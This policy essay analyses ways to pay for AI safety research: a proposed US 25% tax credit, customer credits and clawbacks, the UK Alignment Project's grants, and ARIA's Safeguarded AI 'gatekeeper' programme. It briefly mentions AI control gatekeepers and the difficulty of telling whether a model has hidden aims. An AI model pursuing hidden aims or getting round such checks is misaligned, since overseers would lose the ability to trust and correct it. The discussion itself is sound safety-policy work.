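In 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for a 25% tax credit on developers' safety research. Under its two-page memo, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer would have to spend more on such research than it did the year before, publish its findings except for details that would endanger security, and keep a public policy on how it will handle growing risks. The credit would cover eight fields: AI governance, security, safety, alignment, transparency, bias and fairness, data privacy, and human-AI collaboration. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service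 would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

Axios reported that the group was lobbying Republicans, who had almost no interest in new AI rules at the time, to put the credit in a budget reconciliation package. The reconciliation act that Congress passed in July 2025 did not include the credit.

Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, explains the formula with an imaginary developer called Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. The formula gives a quarter of that spending, $10 million, which Haykel describes as income on which Matrix would pay no tax. That would make it a deduction, worth $2.1 million at the 21% federal corporate tax rate, or about 5% of the cost of the research. A true credit would take the whole $10 million off Matrix's tax bill, which is 25% of the cost.

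Matrix makes a profit, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not, so they owe little or no tax for a credit to reduce. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the government could pay loss-making developers in cash or let them sell their credits to other companies. Otherwise, the plan would give little or no incentive to some of the developers whose research matters most.

Haykel writes that the requirement to exceed the previous year's spending ensures that the credit pays for new research. But a developer that beats last year's figure by a single dollar collects the credit on everything it spends. Suppose Matrix spent $40 million last year and is considering three plans for the next four years:

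| Spending plan | Total spending | Total credit |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million every year | $160 million | None |
| One dollar more each year than the year before | $160 million | $40 million |
| $20 million and $60 million in alternate years | $160 million | $30 million |

All three plans buy about the same amount of research. Fast-growing developers would also meet the requirement without changing their own plans. If Matrix spends $40 million and collects a $10 million credit, the extra research is worth more than the credit cost only if Matrix would otherwise have spent less than $30 million.

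Congress could instead pay the 25% only on the increase over the previous year. Each dollar that Matrix added this year would earn 25 cents but reduce next year's credit by the same amount, so Matrix would have little reason to add it. Measuring the increase from a fixed year, such as 2024, would solve both problems for a while. After several years of rapid growth, though, most of the credit would again go to research that developers had already planned.

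The 25% rate is also low for research that mainly helps other people. Under the subsidy rule, 25% is the right rate for a developer that keeps three quarters of the value of its discoveries. Suppose a $10 million project is worth $40 million to society, but the developer would keep only $4 million of that. The right rate would be 90%. A 25% credit lowers the developer's cost to $7.5 million, so it still won't do the project. With the same credit, it would go ahead with a $10 million project that is worth $12 million to society and earns the developer $8 million. The credit therefore favours work that improves the developer's own products.

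The publication requirement makes the research more useful to the public but less attractive to the developer. If publishing its findings would cost Matrix $15 million in lost advantage over its rivals, it would rather keep them secret than collect $10 million. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), the law professor Yonathan Arbel suggests another way to spread safety methods. A developer could patent a method but would have to license it to anyone at a modest, fair rate. The inventor would then have a reason to reveal the method, although the royalty would keep some rivals from using it.

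### Credits for customers and repayment after a failure

Arbel and the tax scholar Mirit Eyal-Cohen propose a broader scheme in *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026). They estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. Their scheme would offer a tax credit for safety research and tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products. It would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work.

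The main argument for the scheme is political. American policymakers see AI as a race with China and reject most regulation because it would burden only American companies. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel reply that a tax credit can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable. A government that refuses to slow its own developers might therefore still subsidise their safety research.

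The point about who bears the cost is fair, but a credit that works will still slow a developer slightly. Arbel expects it to influence where a research director assigns the next team of engineers or cluster of chips, and a team working on safety is not building a stronger model. The credit can also change only close decisions. Suppose a $100 million cluster would bring the company $80 million if used for safety research. A 25% credit raises that to $105 million, which beats a capability project worth $100 million but not one worth $150 million. In a race for a very large prize, many capability projects may be worth far more than that.

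Arbel bases the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. The companies already had plenty of money, so he argues that the credit changed what they spent it on. This is a good reply to the worry that research credits work mainly on small firms that have trouble borrowing, as in the British study. But the Act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the number of approvals does not show what the tax credit achieved alone. Narotzki, who reviewed an earlier draft of the tax scheme, notes that regulators test whether a drug works before approving it, while AI safety research has no point at which it has clearly succeeded.

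The customer credit would reward customers for using safe systems. In Arbel's example, a business choosing between two AI providers would get a 10% credit on every token it buys from the one with a safety certificate. Foreign developers could earn the certificate too, so the credit could influence companies that a tax break for American research would not reach. Arbel points to Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers that redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives.

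The cost of the customer credit depends on sales, not the cost of safety. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $20 million a year and prevents $100 million of harm. If the developer sells $200 million of AI services, a 10% credit costs the treasury $20 million, about the price of the safeguard. If it sells $2 billion, the credit costs $200 million for the same safeguard. Like other subsidies for use, the credit would also lead people to use the product more, which could offset some of the gain in safety.

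Taking back tax benefits after a serious failure works like a small ex-post tax. A developer that had collected $10 million a year in tax credits for five years would owe $50 million, even if its system did $1 billion of harm. A rival that had done no qualifying research would have nothing to repay. The rule could therefore discourage risky developers from claiming the credit, and would give those that did claim it a reason to hide failures.

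The earlier draft dealt with this partly by adding tax surcharges for preventable risks, which Narotzki describes as Pigouvian taxes. A surcharge would reach developers that had never claimed a credit. It would also raise American companies' costs, so the argument that the scheme burdens nobody applies only to its credits. According to Narotzki, the draft acknowledges that companies might lobby for weak standards or move abroad, and that tax officials might lack the expertise to judge claims about AI.

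### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. The project began with more than £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia also support the project.

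A joint fund of this kind partly solves the problem of the ten factories that each waited for another to pay for research. Every contributor can use the findings and see that others are paying. Countries can also share the work. For example, Canada's AI safety institute chose to fund projects by four Canadian researchers through the scheme, according to Amii (2026), a research institute where two of them work. But the fund depends on voluntary contributions, and developers that contribute may have views about which of AI's dangers the research should examine.

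The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its staff judged each one on relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks with a research sponsor to improve its plan and budget before expert reviewers and a final board decided. The institute funded 60 projects, with grants of between £50,000 and £1 million, averaging about £450,000. It normally pays each month in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones.

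This process gives officials much better information than a tax return would. They see a plan before they spend anything and can stop paying if the team does not carry it out. But the process is slow and takes a lot of expert time, since the institute had to assess more than 13 applications for every one it funded.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes explanations and another checks them. Another grant went to economists at Yale and MIT, who are studying how the rules around an AI system, including what it remembers and forgets, affect its behaviour. The project has announced the numbers of applications and awards, which measure interest in the field but are not yet evidence that the research has made any AI system safer.

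The UK AI Security Institute announced that applications for another round would open in summer 2026. Its later page, *The Alignment Project*, says applications are closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although other academic grants should follow. Researchers planning careers around public funding need more certainty than this, and a ten-year tax credit would offer more.

The institute also runs smaller schemes. Its Systemic AI Safety programme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect services such as hospitals and financial markets from AI-related failures. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* describes a separate Challenge Fund, which offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each. These public schemes are not small by the field's standards, since the private AI Safety Fund, backed by leading developers and philanthropists, had just over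 $10 million to give away.

In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, part of the £415 million security package. That money is for research, testing models and writing technical standards, so only some of it is a research subsidy.

### Safeguarded AI and a cancelled competition

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with a budget of £59 million. The programme began in 2024 and ends in late 2027. Its original aim was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful AI system act only after a mathematical check showed that the action met a safety standard. ARIA planned to pay up to five teams to spend three and a half months on detailed proposals, then give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning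 the gatekeeper required.

ARIA cancelled the competition for the £18 million shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, the programme's director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the capabilities he had planned to pay for would probably arrive soon "by default". ARIA moved the money to an open-source toolkit for checking software and other systems mathematically.

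ARIA noticed that the research it was funding would happen anyway and stopped in time, which funders rarely do. It could stop because it had divided the money into stages and had not yet signed the large contract. The American malaria vaccine programme, by contrast, kept paying for disappointing work for years. Plans for AI research can also go out of date quickly. ARIA published its original plan in early 2024 and abandoned a major part of it less than two years later, while the American tax credit would keep the same structure for ten years.

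The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. In May 2026 ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for teams that use AI to build critical software and prove mathematically that it has certain security properties. Three to six teams would receive about £2.5–3.5 million each. In each eight-week cycle, a team builds for six weeks, an independent team attacks the result for one week, and the last week is for reviewing the attack and choosing the next target. ARIA has since moved to rolling applications, which it reviews every quarter.

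Independent attacks are a better test of a component than a researcher's own report. They cannot find every fault, but a component that survives several expert attempts to break it is probably harder to break than one nobody has attacked. The test depends on having something definite to attack. An outside team can try to get through a firewall, but would find it harder to attack a theory of how future AI systems might form goals.

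### Objections to credits and to grants

The main objections to paying for safety research do not affect tax credits and grants equally:

| Objection | Tax credits for companies | Public grants |
|---|---|---|
| The research would have happened anyway | A serious problem, because developers claim for work already planned | Smaller, because officials can choose neglected projects |
| The research also makes AI more capable | Worse, because developers prefer projects that improve their products | Applies, but officials can weigh the danger |
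| Nobody can tell safety work from product work | A serious problem | Smaller, because reviewers see the plan first |
| There are too few researchers | Applies | Applies |
| Developers won't use findings that cost them money | Applies, though a developer knows its own methods | Applies fully |

### When safety research makes AI more capable

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared language models' scores on safety tests with their scores on general ability. On many of the safety tests, more capable models scored higher. A developer could therefore train a larger model and report its higher safety score as progress on safety. But some dangers grow with ability, since a more capable model may know more about making weapons.

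Arbel still treated this overlap as a serious difficulty in April 2026. The finding shows that many tests measure ability along with safety, but not that safety research makes models more capable.

Some publicly funded safety research might also improve AI performance. One grant from the Alignment Project, a public programme, supports physicists at Stanford who want to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. They will also test whether a technical change can speed up training and improve the model's performance. If it works, developers will probably use the faster method whether or not it makes their models easier to control.

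ARIA's toolkit is meant to help developers. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on its problems, which would make the models better at writing proofs. He calls this a "win-win", because better models would make the toolkit more useful. The argument is fairly strong for proofs, because a small, trusted program checks every step and a model has little chance of being rewarded for a wrong proof. But skill in formal reasoning may be useful for many other things, including some that nobody has made safe.

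How much these gains matter depends on how soon they would have come without public money. If companies would have made the same discovery three months later, a grant that brings it forward adds three months of danger. That is probably worth accepting if the grant also brings a safety method forward by five years. The trade-off is unfavourable when the research advances AI capabilities by years and safety by months, so a funder would want to estimate both before paying.

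Under a tax credit, nobody makes this comparison for each project. The developer chooses from eight broad fields, and in the earlier example it chose the project that earned it $8 million. One field, research on how people and AI can work together effectively, could cover much of the design of an ordinary chatbot.

### What an auditor could check

A tax credit for safety research requires someone to decide which spending qualifies. Arbel says the companion article proposes independent attestation and audits. He also argues that companies would gain little by cheating, because they already have every reason to spend on capability research. In his view, an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy into more capability research would be irrational, and discovery would damage the company's reputation.

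This reply applies to companies that divert the money to other research, but not to those that relabel other spending as research, because relabelling takes no elaborate scheme. The Chinese firms that reported office costs as research only had to change their accounts.

An outside auditor would have trouble checking a developer's claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI development is so opaque that policymakers often cannot tell whether a company's safety claims reflect a real reduction in risk. Publication lets other researchers judge the findings, but it does not show what the work cost, so a company could charge $40 million to a project that needed $4 million.

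In an earlier draft, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel favoured starting with broad but verifiable kinds of spending, such as testing a system against attack, and refining the list later. Waiting for perfect measures would leave the present imbalance in place. Their approach is reasonable at a modest credit rate, but less so at the much higher rates that widely shared research might justify.

An auditor could also adjust safety scores for general ability. Suppose that, across many models, a ten-point gain in ability usually comes with an eight-point gain on a safety test. If a new model gains ten points in ability and twelve in safety, its safety score is four points higher than expected, and the government could reward only those four. The adjustment would remove the easiest way to present a stronger model as a safer one, but it would not catch a developer that trained its model to pass the test.

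Even research that qualifies can serve a company's other purposes. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) catalogues technologies that companies present as protecting safety, privacy or fairness, but which can also help them avoid existing rules or influence future ones. The American plan covers all three areas, so a developer might collect the credit for a privacy method and then argue that the method makes a privacy law unnecessary.

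Grant programmes have less trouble than tax incentives with other work being labelled as safety research. The Alignment Project's reviewers read a plan and a budget for a specific piece of work, usually by a university or a non-profit that has no product to pass off as research. They still have to judge whether a project on economics or pure mathematics will help with safety, and they may be wrong. But a bad decision costs at most £1 million, while a loose definition in a tax law applies to every company that claims.

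### Human researchers and AI researchers

The Alignment Project turned away more than 90% of its applicants, which suggests that many people would do safety research if someone paid them. Funding the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out would have cost about £18 million at the average grant. This is a useful estimate of how much more one programme could have spent quickly without lowering its standards much, though it is far less than the $310 billion a year that Jones recommends.

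The number of applications also overstates the supply of researchers. Some applicants would have done similar work anyway, some applied to several funders, and many may have been new to the field. The institute sought people from other subjects, including mathematics and economics, which can expand a small field without bidding up the salaries of existing researchers. A company credit is more likely to raise those salaries, because developers compete for the same few experts on advanced models.

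AI systems that do research could ease the shortage, and ARIA's programme relies on them. Proving that software is secure used to take a lot of skilled labour. According to ARIA, verifying the 9,300 lines of one well-known secure program took 27 person-years, or roughly seven lines per person per week. In a 2025 test, ordinary language models produced programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, but only 27% in another.

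ARIA expects each cybersecurity team to have only two to four people. It allows up to about £200,000 of computing for each eight-week cycle, and over the full 15 months computing could take around half of a team's budget. Spending on computing does not raise researchers' wages, and funders can increase it much faster than they can train new scientists.

The approach works for proofs because they are easy to check, whoever or whatever wrote them. People still have to specify what the software should be proved to do, and ARIA warns that a specification may omit a real route of attack. Many questions in AI safety cannot be checked mechanically. If an AI system reports that another model has no hidden aims, a person has to judge whether the report is right and whether the system that wrote it can be trusted. Using AI labour for such questions would shift the shortage from people who can do research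 to people who can evaluate it.

AI labour also makes capability research cheaper. If AI systems doubled the output of both safety and capability research, developers would have better safety methods but also more powerful models to apply them to. Public money for AI labour helps most when it goes to work that would otherwise get little of that labour. The cancelled ARIA competition is a warning that the faster AI improves, the more often a funder will pay for something that would soon have been nearly free.

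### Will developers use what the research finds?

Even a free safety method takes a developer time and money to use. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, OpenAI reportedly rushed its safety tests in 2024 to launch GPT-4o on time. An analysis after the launch found the model was more persuasive than the company's standards allowed. OpenAI already had the tests, so more research on testing would not have solved that problem.

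Arbel is more hopeful and begins with the history of the seat belt. Ford offered belts for $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over its rivals. In 1959 Volvo made the three-point belt standard, let other carmakers use the design, and became famous for safety. Arbel believes an American AI company could do the same, with help from tax credits, preference in government purchasing and a presidential medal for safety research.

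The same history also supports requiring the safety measure by law. Every carmaker could use the design for free from 1959, but American law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, and it took decades for most people to wear them. Drivers who wear seat belts at least protect themselves, whereas monitoring against a remote AI catastrophe mostly protects strangers.

Arbel's evidence that recognition works is not very strong either. Workplaces in an American government scheme that honours good safety practice have injury rates about 50% below the average for their industries. But the scheme admits workplaces that already have good records, so the gap does not show how much the honour improved their safety.

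Safeguarded AI has had to change its plans because of this problem. The programme originally hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade the world to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers, which limit what an AI system can do. A developer that used a gatekeeper when its competitors did not might lose customers to them. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that developers had released high-risk AI more openly than the programme had assumed.

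Users have their own reasons to adopt the programme's new work. For example, a water company that installs a verified firewall protects its own pumps. Funding this work is a sensible use of public money where no tax or rule is likely, but it does less to protect people from an AI system if they are customers of neither its developer nor the water company.

Research can make developers more careful without a new law if courts take it into account. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what other companies do. Once a public programme has shown that a safeguard works at a modest cost, a developer that ignores the safeguard will find it harder to argue that it took proper care. Arbel makes a similar point about safety practices that tax credits encourage.

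That route depends on evidence that the safeguard works, which developers and courts often lack. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found better methods for training and monitoring models but said their effect on actual harm was often uncertain. Research that measures how well existing safeguards work could therefore be more valuable than its direct findings suggest, because it would also give judges and regulators something definite to require.
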